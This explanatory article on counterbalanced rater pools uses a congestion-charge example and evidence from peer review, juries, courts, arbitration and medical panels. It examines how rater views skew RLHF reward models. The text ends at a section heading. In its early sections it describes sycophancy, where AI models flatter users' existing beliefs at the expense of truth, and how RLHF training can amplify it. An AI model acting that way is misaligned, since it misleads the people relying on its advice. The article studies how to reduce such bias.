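# Counterbalanced rater pools: evaluating AI advice with equal numbers of people who hold opposing views

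## What is a counterbalanced rater pool, and what problem does it address?

A counterbalanced rater pool is a group of raters with equal numbers of people on opposing sides of the subject on which an artificial intelligence (AI) system is giving advice. A rater is anyone who scores a piece of advice or chooses between two pieces. Suppose a city asks an AI system whether to adopt a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours, and wants people to judge the answer before relying on it. Many of those people already support or oppose the charge, and raters tend to give higher marks to advice they agree with. A counterbalanced pool includes as many supporters as opponents so that neither side's preference decides the score.

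The word "counterbalanced" comes from experimental psychology. A researcher comparing two tasks counterbalances them by giving half the participants one task first and the other half the reverse order. Participants still tire, but across the whole group this no longer favours either task. With raters, the designer balances the prior view, or prior for short, which is what a person believes or favours on the question before seeing the advice.

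### How ratings become scores and rewards

In the simplest use of ratings, a developer averages the marks that a panel gives to two AI advisers and concludes that the one with the higher average advises better. Developers also use ratings to train AI systems, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answer a person would pick. The AI is then trained further to produce answers with a high predicted reward.

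Reward models are usually fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each answer a reward *r* and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Suppose two pieces of advice are equally good, one for the charge and one against, but three in four raters choose the one for it because they support the charge. The fitted reward for that advice will be higher by ln 3, about 1.1, and no one can tell from the preference data alone whether the gap reflects the raters' views or a real difference in quality.

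Most research on this problem concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they already believe at the expense of truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters reward answers that accept the user's premise, the reward model can learn that agreement is good, and training on that reward can make the AI model more sycophantic. This happens when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the high-reward answers the AI model was already producing.

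Raters often reward agreement, but not always. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that users rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares three sets of human choices and finds a more mixed pattern. The preferred answer was often the more validating one in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote between models, and in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers play the part of users. In the third set, Community Alignment, raters often marked validation down. The paper concludes that the signal depends on the particular mix of claims, users and instructions. The designer of a rater pool therefore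 has some influence over it, through choosing the raters and writing the instructions.

If most of the people who rate an AI's policy advice support congestion charges, training on their ratings pushes the AI towards recommending congestion charges to every city that asks. This differs from sycophancy, in which a model adapts to the views a user reveals, because it happens even when the user reveals none.

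### Advice that no outcome corrects

In mathematics or programming, a developer can eventually catch a bad rating because the proof fails or the program crashes, and can then rely on that check instead of the ratings. Policy advice is much harder to check. If the city adopts the charge and traffic falls by a tenth, the cause may be the charge, a rise in fuel prices or a new tram line. No one can observe the same years in the same city both with and without the charge. Comparison with similar cities reduces the uncertainty without removing it, and the results arrive long after the developer has finished training the model. Even if people knew all the effects, they would still disagree about how to weigh shorter journeys against the cost to a night-shift cleaner who has to drive.

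Because the ratings stand in for the outcome, any systematic distortion in them also distorts the score. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal led from the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that the distortions psychologists have documented in human judgement over decades contaminate the feedback used to train production AI systems. They also argue that researchers have rarely applied that literature to the rating of open-ended text.

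### The same study with a different ending

The prior-agreement effect is a distortion in which a rating rises because the advice matches the rater's prior view, not because the advice is better. To isolate it, an experimenter has to change the conclusion and keep everything else the same. Researchers have done this several times with peer review, the vetting of scientific papers by other scientists, and found that experts are susceptible too.

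Abramowitz and colleagues (1975) sent psychologists a short empirical report comparing the psychological well-being of student political activists and non-activists. The report had two versions, which were identical except that the words for activists and non-activists were swapped in the results and discussion. The reviewers, some more liberal than others, believed they were helping to test a new evaluation form. As Borjas and Breznau (2026) recount in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, left-leaning psychologists ranked the manuscript significantly higher when it reported that the activists were healthier. The less liberal reviewers did not show this preference, but Abramowitz and colleagues had not identified any conservatives among them. The bias appeared in verdicts on whether to publish, but the results on specific criteria of scientific quality were largely null,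 which suggests that raters who have to answer narrow questions have less room to reward a conclusion they like.

A more recent experiment in Norway used a subject closer to policy. Finseraas, in *Ideologiske skjevheter i (trygde)forskningen?* ("Ideological biases in (social security) research?"), describes how he, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud asked Norwegian social scientists to evaluate two invented studies. One was a randomised trial of dialogue meetings between ethnic Norwegians and newly arrived refugees. The experimenters randomised whether the study concluded that the meetings made participants' attitudes more liberal or less liberal. Reviewers of the less liberal version rated the study as poorer in quality and less important, although the design was the same. The second study was about robots in elder care, a less ideological subject, and its conclusion made no difference to the ratings.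 This makes a general preference for encouraging findings a less likely explanation for the first result.

The fullest numbers come from Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*. He chose 75 guest reviewers of a journal that championed behaviourist methods, such as rewarding children for schoolwork, and received 67 reviews. The manuscript described a fictitious experiment on a sore point for behaviourists: whether rewards undermine a child's interest once they stop. One group of reviewers read results favourable to rewards, and another read the same tables and graph with the labels of two curves exchanged. On a scale from 0 to 6:

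| What reviewers rated | Welcome results | Unwelcome results |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Every gap except the one for relevance was statistically significant. The methodology section was identical word for word, so the 1.8-point gap there is an effect of prior agreement on the criterion that should be least affected by it. This is a reason not to be too reassured by the null results of Abramowitz and colleagues. Reviewers' methodology marks also had a correlation of 0.94 with their final recommendations in these two groups, as if a single overall impression had produced both.

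An unwelcome conclusion made reviewers read more carefully, which was part of the mechanism. Mahoney had accidentally left a mistake in the manuscript, which said that eight children had been divided into groups of three. This is impossible, and 71.4% of the reviewers who read unwelcome results pointed it out, compared with 25% of those who read welcome results.

These groups held only a dozen or so reviewers each, so the exact effect sizes deserve little weight. Mahoney also inferred his reviewers' views from their connection with the journal and recruited nobody from the opposing school. Abramowitz and colleagues similarly had no identified conservatives, and Finseraas reports that 82% of Norwegian social scientists support one of four left or green parties, against 44% of the electorate. There is therefore good evidence that experts favour conclusions they agree with, but little evidence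 that experts on the other side do so equally. Training does not seem to remove the bias. In the conference study *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations* (Doebel and Hassani, 2023), beliefs about a hypothesis swayed psychological scientists' evaluations of invented findings more than undergraduates' evaluations.

### When agreement is a reasonable clue

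Some of this can be rational. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro pointed out in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) that a rational reader who is unsure how reliable a source is will think better of it when its reports match what the reader already expects. A report that contradicts well-founded knowledge is more likely to be wrong, so its source is more likely to be unreliable.

Suppose a rater is 80% confident that the charge would reduce congestion. She thinks the AI adviser is equally likely to be good, meaning right nine times in ten, or useless, meaning right half the time. If the adviser predicts less congestion, a good adviser would make that prediction with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and a useless one with probability 0.5, so her confidence that the adviser is good rises from 50% to about 60%. If it predicts no reduction, the probabilities are 0.26 and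 0.5, and her confidence falls to about 34%. Her reasoning is correct and involves no vanity or loyalty. An opponent who starts at 20% and reasons just as correctly would rate the adviser higher for predicting no reduction.

Asking raters to be fair will not remove the effect, because fair raters show it too. Balancing the pool makes the ratings worse when one of the priors rests on solid knowledge. If an adviser assumes that drivers never respond to prices, raters who know better should mark it down, and adding an equal number of people who share the error would raise the score of bad advice. Balancing is most justified when informed people disagree and the evidence has not settled the matter.

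Gentzkow and Shapiro built their argument into a model of the news market, in which outlets slant their reports towards customers' beliefs to look reliable. In the model, outlets slant less when customers later receive independent evidence of the truth. An AI adviser trained on ratings is in a similar position to these outlets, and on a question such as the congestion charge, raters mostly don't receive that later evidence.

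### Four raters and a congestion charge

Suppose the adviser writes a memo recommending the charge, and the memo deserves 6 out of 10 on its merits. Supporters and opponents of the charge both add two points to advice they agree with and subtract two from advice they dislike. If the pool has four supporters and no opponents, every rater gives the memo 8. If it has two of each, the same memo gets 8, 8, 4 and 4, an average of 6.

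A competing memo argues against the charge and is slightly better, deserving a 7. Four supporters of the charge give it an average of 5, three points below the weaker memo, so a developer who trains on their ratings teaches the adviser to write more memos like the weaker one. Two supporters and two opponents give the competing memo 5, 5, 9 and 9, for an average of 7, which ranks it above the weaker memo.

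The balanced average equals the true score in this example because the bias is symmetric, meaning that opposing sides distort their ratings by equal amounts in opposite directions. If opponents took three points off the first memo and supporters still added two, the balanced average would be 5.5, which is closer to the true score than 8 but not equal to it. Balancing also does not correct a shared bias, an error that raters on every side make in the same direction, such as overrating long and confident prose.

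### Random, representative and neutral pools

A random sample gives everyone in a population the same chance of selection. In a large city that divides evenly over the charge, a random draw of four raters contains two from each side only 37.5% of the time, and one draw in eight comes entirely from a single side. Larger samples reduce this chance imbalance, but they still reproduce whatever lean the population has. A representative sample deliberately matches the population's shares, so it reproduces the lean too. If 70% of residents support the charge, a representative pool gives the first memo an average of 6.8 and the second 6.2, so the weaker memo again scores higher. Those averages are useful to a mayor who wants to know how residents would receive each memo, but they are a poor guide to which memo is sounder.

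Drawing raters at random from a profession can make the pool lean further to one side. According to Finseraas's figures, 17% of Norwegian social scientists disagree that immigration policy should become more liberal, compared with 47% of the population. Anyone building a counterbalanced pool of these experts to rate advice on immigration would have to recruit heavily from that 17%.

An alternative is a pool of neutral raters, who have no prior views on the dispute to cancel out. In *Confirmation Bias*, a study of how people oversee AI systems, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) describe a judge with neutral priors as the ideal, but add that practice may fall short of it. Neutral residents may be scarce in a well-known local dispute, and some will be neutral because they have never thought about traffic. They may also have a prior about the adviser. Recchia and colleagues warn that even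 highly trained judges may assume that a capable model is competent at the task in hand, and being neutral about the charge doesn't prevent that.

There is some evidence that moderates do better work on contested subjects. Borjas and Breznau studied 71 research teams that used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. When other participants reviewed the teams' statistical models blind, they scored the models of strongly pro- and anti-immigration teams lower than those of moderate teams. But this evidence concerns people who produce research rather than people who rate it. A published rebuttal, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, also disputes the study's main finding and argues that the study shows no detectable bias.

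Neutral raters may also lack a reason to read closely. In Mahoney's experiment, reviewers who saw no results, and so had no conclusion to like or dislike, noticed the impossible group sizes 35.7% of the time, about half the rate of those who disliked the conclusion. The comparison is imperfect because the mistake appeared once in the copies without results and twice in the others. Still, it suggests an advantage of recruiting committed people from both sides, since half the pool will be looking for flaws whichever side the AI adviser takes on the charge.

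## How do juries, courts and expert panels balance opposing views?

Courts were giving seats to opposing sides centuries ago. Other institutions have since developed their own ways of including them, and American law requires federal advisory committees to balance their members' views. Researchers have measured how several of these bodies work. Only some of the findings apply to a counterbalanced pool, because members of these bodies usually meet and argue before they decide, whereas a rater usually works alone.

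### Juries: equal halves and equal strikes

An English statute of 1354 entitled a foreigner in a dispute with an English subject to a jury of six foreigners and six English people, if the town had enough foreigners. Lawyers called this the jury *de medietate linguae*, "of half tongue", and Parliament kept it until 1870. English juries had to be unanimous, so neither half could outvote the other. But the law balanced nationality, which is only a rough guide to what a juror thinks. The six foreigners could come from any country, so a Florentine wool merchant's jury might include his Flemish competitors.

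Modern American courts summon jury candidates at random and don't reserve seats for either side. The lawyers for each party can then remove a fixed number of candidates without giving a reason, using peremptory challenges, or strikes. They use these on the candidates who seem most hostile to their case, so the jury loses people from both extremes.

Suppose a city ranked ten residents from the strongest opponent of the congestion charge (1) to its strongest supporter (10), then chose four raters by letting a representative of each side strike three people. The supporters' representative would strike 1, 2 and 3, and the opponents' representative would strike 8, 9 and 10. If the ten were evenly divided, this would leave two mild opponents and two mild supporters. If seven of the ten supported the charge, the supporters' representative would remove every opponent, leaving four mild supporters.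 The pool would then be less extreme than the original group, but the share of supporters would have risen from 70% to 100%.

Moro and Van der Linden (2024), in *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation*, found a similar trade-off when they modelled two common procedures. In the "struck" procedure, lawyers see all the candidates before striking any, as in the example. In "strike and replace", they see candidates one at a time or in small groups, and must decide whether to strike without knowing who comes next. The struck procedure was better at keeping extreme jurors out but worse at representing minorities. Strike and replace did much better for minorities only when the minority and the majority were heavily polarised.

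*Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of jury selection in which prosecutors disproportionately struck younger candidates and defence lawyers disproportionately struck older ones. As a result, people at either end of the age range were less likely to serve.

Diamond, Peery and colleagues (2009), in *Achieving Diversity on the Jury*, examined whether opposing lawyers' strikes cancelled out by race in 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois. According to the American Bar Foundation's 2010 summary of the study, also titled *Achieving Diversity on the Jury*, defence lawyers struck 25.3% of the black men available to them and 13.4% of the other men, while plaintiffs' lawyers tended to spare black candidates and strike wealthier ones. The two sides' strikes together left the racial make-up of the candidates essentially unchanged.

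Jury size mattered far more. Black people made up a quarter of the candidates, yet 28.1% of the six-member juries had no black member, compared with 2.1% of the 12-member juries. Diamond and colleagues concluded that strikes cancelled out at both sizes, because the share of juries with at least two black members was close to what a random draw would produce: 41.7% against an expected 45.5% for juries of six, and 82.2% against 84.2% for juries of 12. But a random draw of six would produce a jury with no black member only about 18% of the time, well below the actual 28.1%. There were only 89 six-member juries, so chance may explain part of the gap, but strikes probably cancelled out less completely in those juries than they concluded.

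Effects that cancel out on average can still harm one side in a single trial. In *Down to the Last Strike*, Kostyshak and Sukhatme (2025) studied parties who drew an unfavourable set of potential jurors by chance. They took a lawyer's use of every available strike as the sign of a bad draw. Juries convicted defendants with a bad draw more often, by about 19 percentage points for Black defendants, so the strikes had not made up for the bad luck.

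Arizona abolished peremptory strikes in January 2022. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Jury Selection Changes in Arizona Lead to More Representative Juries*, more people of colour have served on juries in Maricopa County since then. This suggests that the two sides' strikes had not fully cancelled each other out, although a comparison of 2019 with 2022 cannot rule out other causes, such as the pandemic.

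A developer who can find out candidates' views doesn't need strikes and can fill an equal number of seats from each side, as was done with the half-foreign jury. Strikes make more sense when two adversaries know the candidates' leanings and the organiser does not.

### Sweden's politically appointed lay judges

Studies of American juries mostly have to infer jurors' leanings from race or age, but researchers in Sweden could use the political parties of lay judges. One professional judge and three lay judges hear serious criminal cases there. Political parties nominate the lay judges in proportion to their share of the vote, and local councils appoint them for four-year terms. In Gothenburg, the court's coordinators try to put members of different parties on the same panel.

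*Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2015) examines 956 cases from the Gothenburg District Court, most of them involving violence or threats. The court assigned lay judges to cases practically at random, so differences in conviction rates between panels reflect who sat on them rather than the strength of the evidence. The study focuses on parties at the two ends of Swedish politics, including the Left Party, which has a feminist platform, and the far-right, anti-immigration Sweden Democrats.

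Having a Sweden Democrat on the panel did not significantly change the share of charges that ended in conviction across all cases, but raised it by 17 percentage points when the defendant had an Arabic-sounding name. Having a Left Party member raised the share by about 14 points in cases with a female victim, but had no significant effect in other cases.

Balancing raters by party may not cancel out their biases. The Left Party and the Sweden Democrats are opposites on a left–right scale, and their supporters disagree about how harshly courts should punish. But the estimates imply that members from both parties would push a panel towards conviction when the victim is female and the defendant has an Arabic name, so seating one of each would add the two distortions together. The data can't test this directly, because only 20 of the 1,152 defendants faced a panel with both parties on it.

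Anwar and colleagues also separated the effect of a member's vote from the effect of persuasion. Each lay judge's vote counts as much as the professional judge's, and the court records any dissent. Lay judges who sat with a Left Party member or a Sweden Democrat tended to vote more like that colleague, especially if they were inexperienced. The researchers simulated verdicts without this influence and measured the chance of conviction on at least one charge. The Left Party effect in cases with a female victim fell only from 14.2 to 11.6 percentage points, and the Sweden Democrat effect in cases with an Arabic-named defendant fell from 23.0 to 21.7.

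Most of the distortion therefore came from the members' own votes and would have occurred even if they had never spoken to each other. Balance is just as necessary when ratings are collected separately.

Disagreement was easier to see in the simulated cases, where about 20% had at least one dissenting vote. Only 4% of the real cases had a dissent on the verdict, presumably because some lay judges had changed their minds and others had gone along with a majority they could not outvote.

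### Appeal courts and the lone dissenter

American federal appeals courts hear most cases in panels of three randomly assigned judges. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, examined rulings on contested subjects such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental regulation. They classified judges by the party of the president who appointed them.

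| Panel | Share of rulings that were liberal |
|---|---|
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% |
| Two Democratic, one Republican | 50% |
| One Democratic, two Republican | 39% |
| Three Republican appointees | 34% |

Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51% of the time and Republican appointees 38%. If judges voted independently at those rates, majority voting would produce liberal rulings from about 51.5% of all-Democratic panels and 32.3% of all-Republican ones. That is a gap of about 19 points, but the actual gap was 27 points. The expected gap is even smaller after allowing for the fact that judges on the same panel hear the same case, so their votes would tend to coincide. The rest of the actual gap arose because judges voted more in line with their own party's tendency when both colleagues were appointees of that party, and less so when both were appointees of the other.

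There are several possible reasons. A lone judge may find two colleagues persuasive, or may decide that a dissent isn't worth the trouble. Like-minded people also tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other. In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), Cross and Tiller proposed that a judge from the other party acts as a whistleblower. If the majority bends settled law to get the result it wants, she can threaten to expose this in a dissent, which might lead a higher court to reverse the decision. They tested this on cases about when judges should defer to government agencies and reported substantial support.

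Scholars still dispute this explanation. The legal scholar Pauline Kim rejected it, and Linkous and Tiller defended it against her in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*. Larsen and Devins (2026) raise the possibility that appeal judges write separate opinions to show allegiance to a partisan team. If so, a judge may write a dissent more to reach an audience outside the court than to point out the majority's legal mistakes.

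Whistleblowing depends on the majority knowing that someone may expose them. When a supporter of the congestion charge scores a memo at home, nobody on the other side will read her marks or challenge them. Separate raters therefore lack the restraint that a single opponent seems to bring to a panel, but they also avoid the pull towards extremes on panels where everyone agrees.

This restraint did not appear in every kind of case. In abortion and death-penalty cases, party predicted how judges voted, but the other members of the panel made no difference. If residents hold their views on the charge as firmly as those judges did, putting opponents in the same room may not moderate their views. In criminal appeals and two other areas, party did not predict votes at all, so balancing panels by party would have achieved nothing.

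A mixed panel of three is also not balanced, because one party always has a majority. The two kinds of mixed panel differed by 11 points. Kim notes that it is hard to test whether judges decide better in groups when people disagree about what makes one decision better than another. The figures are therefore evidence that mixed panels are less extreme, but not that they are more often right. AI advice on policy is hard to evaluate for the same reason, since people disagree about what makes one piece of advice better than another.

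### Arbitration: two partisans and a chair

Companies and governments often take international disputes to private arbitrators instead of a court. Commonly, each party appoints one arbitrator, and a third, whom neither party chooses alone, chairs the tribunal. Each party then has an arbitrator who is likely to take its argument seriously.

Arbitrators may favour the parties that appointed them. Parties look for arbitrators who already lean their way (a selection effect), and the appointment itself may also make an arbitrator lean towards that party (an affiliation effect). Researchers cannot easily separate these effects using past disputes, because parties don't choose their arbitrators at random.

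In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, Puig and Strezhnev (2017) tested experimentally whether arbitrators favor the party that appoints them. They gave arbitration professionals a short description of an invented dispute and asked how the parties should share the costs. They randomly chose some participants to be told which party had appointed them, and gave the others a blind appointment, which concealed this. In Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, Puig reports that among 266 participants, those who knew which party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to shift costs to the other party than those with blind appointments.

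Similarly, a rater who learns that a developer recruited her as an opponent of the charge may start to rate like a representative of the opponents. The comparison is loose, since no one on the opposing side is paying her or might hire her again, but the developer can avoid telling her which side she was recruited for with almost no effort. Withholding this would not remove the views she already holds. An arbitrator whom a party picked for her known opinions may likewise guess who appointed her once she hears the arguments.

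The experiment measured individual answers, not the decisions of whole tribunals. If both appointees always side with the party that chose them, their votes are tied and the chair decides the case.

The same is true when the dispute is about a sum of money. Suppose the claimant's appointee wants an award of $10 million, the respondent's appointee wants nothing, and the chair thinks $4 million is right. A higher figure would lose by two votes to one, because the chair and the respondent's appointee both prefer $4 million. A lower figure would lose to the chair and the claimant's appointee. The tribunal therefore awards $4 million. It would still do so if the claimant's appointee asked for $20 million, so exaggerating gains nothing. If the tribunal averaged the three figures instead, the same exaggeration would raise the award from about $4.7 million to $8 million.

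The drawback is that the decision depends heavily on the chair. Two opposing partisans can offset each other but cannot correct a chair who leans to one side. A developer could give a neutral rater a similar role by adding one to two supporters and two opponents of the charge. If the partisans' marks are 8, 8, 4 and 4, any mark the neutral rater gives between 4 and 8 becomes the median, the middle mark of the five. If the developer uses the average instead, the neutral rater's mark counts for only a fifth of the result.

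### Medical panels: asking surgeons about surgery

Doctors often have to decide whether a procedure is worthwhile for a kind of patient that no clinical trial has covered. In the 1980s, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which uses expert opinion for these decisions. Its expert panels are more like a rater pool than the other institutions discussed here, because their members give numerical marks in private.

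The organisers first review the research and write a long list of clinical situations, each describing a patient's symptoms, test results and medical history. A panel, often of nine doctors from different specialties, then rates the procedure for each situation from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). The members do this without conferring. At a later meeting, a moderator shows them how their own ratings compare with the spread of everyone's ratings. They discuss the situations they disagreed on, with no pressure from the moderator to agree, and then privately rate the whole list again.

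The procedure counts as "appropriate" in that situation if the median mark is 7 to 9, "inappropriate" if it is 1 to 3, and "uncertain" if it is anything in between. On a panel of nine, the procedure also counts as "uncertain", whatever the median, if at least three members give marks from 1 to 3 and at least three give marks from 7 to 9.

The choice of specialties on an expert panel affects its ratings. Leape and colleagues (1992) found that a panel of surgeons rated carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear an artery that supplies the brain, more favourably than a mixed panel did. Coulter and colleagues (1995) found that a panel of chiropractors likewise rated spinal manipulation for back pain more favourably than a mixed panel did. Kahan and colleagues (1996) compared doctors within mixed panels on several procedures and found that those who performed a procedure tended to rate it highest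 and primary-care doctors lowest.

If surgeons rate an operation slightly higher than other panel members do, replacing one surgeon can change the panel's verdict. Suppose that the surgeons on a panel of nine rate an operation 7 and everyone else rates it 5. With five surgeons, the median is 7 and the panel classes the operation as appropriate. With four, the median is 5 and the panel classes it as uncertain.

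The surgeons may still be right. They know better than other doctors what the operation can achieve, but they also earn their living from it, and we cannot tell from the marks alone how much is knowledge and how much is self-interest. In the congestion charge example, engineers who design charging schemes would be in the same position. Leaving them out would lose expertise, but a pool made up only of them would probably be too favourable.

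Mixing specialties is also weaker than counterbalancing. A family doctor may be less enthusiastic about an operation than the surgeon without opposing it the way some residents oppose a congestion charge. Her rating offsets some of the surgeon's enthusiasm, but there is no reason to expect it to be equally biased in the opposite direction.

### What changes when raters work alone

People who dislike a conclusion tend to catch more mistakes in the case for it, as Mahoney's reviewers did. One such reader on a panel is enough, because she can tell the others. In a pool of separate raters, a supporter of the charge who misses a mistake in a favourable memo never hears about it, so her high mark stands. Judges and arbitrators also usually have to explain their decisions, which gives others something to check, whereas raters give only a mark unless the developer asks for an explanation.

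Equal sides also make ties more likely, and these institutions have different ways of dealing with them:

| Body | Who gets seats | What happens in an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Half-foreign jury | Six foreigners and six English people | No verdict until all 12 agree |
| Swedish criminal court | One professional judge and three party nominees | The defendant goes free, because two votes of four are not a majority |
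| US appeal panel | Three judges, assigned at random | Three votes cannot split evenly |
| Arbitration tribunal | One appointee from each party and a chair | The chair decides |
| RAND/UCLA panel | Doctors from several specialties | The procedure counts as uncertain |

Cohen and colleagues describe how some American states get round the problem by adding a group of unaffiliated members to the commissions that draw electoral districts, alongside equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

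A counterbalanced pool has no chair, but it doesn't always need one when its ratings train an AI model. Suppose 50 supporters and 50 opponents choose between a memo for the charge and a memo against it, and everyone picks the memo that matches their prior view. The vote is 50 to 50, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives both memos the same reward and training on this comparison favours neither. If ten supporters decide that the memo against the charge is better and no opponent crosses over, the vote becomes 60 to 40, and those ten switched votes alone put that memo's reward ln 1.5, or about 0.4, above the other's.

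A tie is less useful if the city needs an answer this month, because someone still has to decide what to do. The developer could bring the raters together to discuss the memos, and experiments with mixed groups have tested how discussion changes people's judgements. The developer could keep the independent ratings by following the RAND/UCLA method, in which panellists mark privately before and after they meet. The organisers can then see who changed their marks and in which direction.

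## Which positions should be represented, and in what proportion?

Before anyone can recruit equal numbers of raters for each position, someone has to decide which positions deserve representation. A medieval court knew that its two sides were foreigners and English people, and an arbitration tribunal has a claimant and a respondent. The developer of an AI adviser on congestion charges has no such list. Some residents want the charge, some oppose it, and others would accept it only if night workers were exempt or only after the city had bought more buses.

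That decision can determine which memo wins, even when every listed position gets the same number of raters. Suppose the earlier memo for the charge deserves 6 and the one against it 7, and raters again shift their marks by two points towards their own side. If the developer recruits ten raters for each of three positions (charge everyone, charge everyone except night workers, and charge no one), 20 of the 30 raters favour some kind of charge, and the weaker memo wins by 6.7 to 6.3. If the developer instead recruits ten supporters of a charge, ten opponents who want more buses and ten opponents who want nothing done, the memo against the charge wins by 7.7 to 5.3.

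### Four ways to share out the seats

Even with only two positions, there are several defensible ways to divide the seats. Suppose that 70% of the city's residents and 90% of transport economists support the charge. A pool of 20 could then look like this:

| Rule | Supporters and opponents | Memo for the charge | Memo against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 10 and 10 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| In proportion to the public | 14 and 6 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
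| In proportion to experts | 18 and 2 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Anyone above a threshold of competence | Depends on who passes | – | – |

With these numbers, the better memo wins only if supporters make up less than 62.5% of the pool. But the example assumes that the memo against the charge is better, which a developer doesn't know. Each rule makes its own assumption about where the truth is likely to lie.

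Giving each side half the seats in a rater pool assumes that the number of people who hold a view is no evidence that the view is right. That is sensible if most people picked up their opinion from their party or their neighbours, but a poor assumption if one side is larger because it has looked at the evidence. An equal split doesn't assume that the truth lies midway between the sides.

An argument that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 can support giving positions seats in proportion to their share of the public. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters make their mistakes independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. A majority of 101 residents who are each right 55% of the time will be right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority will be right about 16% of the time, so the argument should persuade only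 people who already trust the public's judgement on the subject. Mistakes also aren't independent when residents all read the same newspaper. These conditions don't matter if the city only wants to know what its residents prefer.

Following the experts assumes that evidence led them to their view. They may instead have chosen their profession because they already held that view, or they may earn a living from what they recommend, as the surgeons on medical panels do.

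Setting a competence threshold requires a way to test what people know without testing what they conclude. A test could ask candidates whether drivers respond to prices, since anyone it excluded would be plainly mistaken, but asking whether congestion charges are good for cities would exclude opponents. A threshold also doesn't determine the proportions, so the developer still has to combine it with one of the other rules or accept whatever mix of people passes.

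### Can a court tell whether a committee is balanced?

American judges have argued about these choices for decades under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which governs the committees that advise federal agencies. The Act requires each committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee has to perform, but it does not specify which points of view to include or how many seats each should get.

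The best-known dispute began when the Department of Agriculture set up a committee to recommend safety criteria for microbes in food. According to Quimbee's *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee*, a summary of the case for law students, the members were six federal employees, six employees of food companies, two professors, two food researchers and two agriculture officials. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, and several other organisations sued because they thought none of the members represented consumers. They lost in 1989, but the three appeal judges each gave a different opinion.

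Judge Laurence Silberman, in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, argued that courts cannot apply the standard at all, because the points of view on any subject are almost endless and a judge has no principled way to choose which ones deserve seats. He compared this choice to a congressional chairman's decision about which witnesses to call, which is political. He also asked whether, even with only two or three clear positions, one representative of each would be enough, or fairness would require an even split, or one person might be enough if she were especially persuasive.

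He also doubted that anyone could identify a representative of consumers. Everyone eats, so every member of the committee was already a consumer. Public Citizen generally wanted more regulation, but other people believe regulation harms consumers by raising prices. The group's lawyer conceded that the free-market economist Milton Friedman might qualify as a consumer representative.

Judge Harry Edwards disagreed in the same case. He argued that Congress wrote the requirement to limit agencies, and that courts regularly apply standards just as vague. For example, the Supreme Court had enforced a law that banned highways through parks unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. He thought the difficulty of defining a fair balance might justify giving agencies the benefit of the doubt, but not ignoring the requirement. In his view, a food safety committee with no consumer representative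 broke the law.

Edwards read the Act as letting courts infer a member's point of view from her job and background, so he would not have asked members for their opinions. Silberman pointed out that this inference can fail, since some large corporations campaign for stricter regulation of their own industries. A pool that gave seats to drivers, shopkeepers and bus passengers would have the same weakness if most of its drivers wanted emptier roads.

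The third judge, Daniel Friedman, was willing to decide whether the committee was balanced, and he concluded that the plaintiffs had not shown it was unbalanced. He regarded the committee's work as mainly technical and scientific, while Edwards thought that food safety also involved policy choices. They therefore disagreed more about the committee's purpose than about the meaning of balance.

Edwards used earlier cases to show that the balance a group needs depends on its task. A commission studying which government activities belonged in the private sector did not need a critic of privatisation, because it was not deciding whether privatisation was a good idea. Another commission could consist entirely of business leaders while it looked for ways to run the government more cheaply. But when it moved on to policies affecting food benefit recipients, a court found it unbalanced because it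 included none of them. Similarly, if a city has already adopted a congestion charge and asks an AI adviser where to put the cameras, the raters need to know about cameras and roads. The pool needs opponents of the charge when the city is asking whether to have one.

Later courts continued to disagree. In *Public Citizen v. DHHS* (1992), a district judge complained that the appeal court's decisions on fair balance had produced a "legal quagmire". Judge N. Randy Smith (2008), in *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade*, agreed with Silberman that the requirement gave courts no meaningful standard, at least for the trade committees in that case. But in 2020 the First Circuit, the federal appeal court in Boston, held that judges could enforce the requirement.

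Silberman's objection is weaker against a developer than against a court. He thought unelected judges should not choose the points of view, but he accepted that agencies and politicians could. A developer may choose them too, or ask the city council to, provided that whoever publishes the scores also publishes the list of positions and the reasons for it, since nobody can defend the list as neutral.

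### Who counts as an expert on vaccines?

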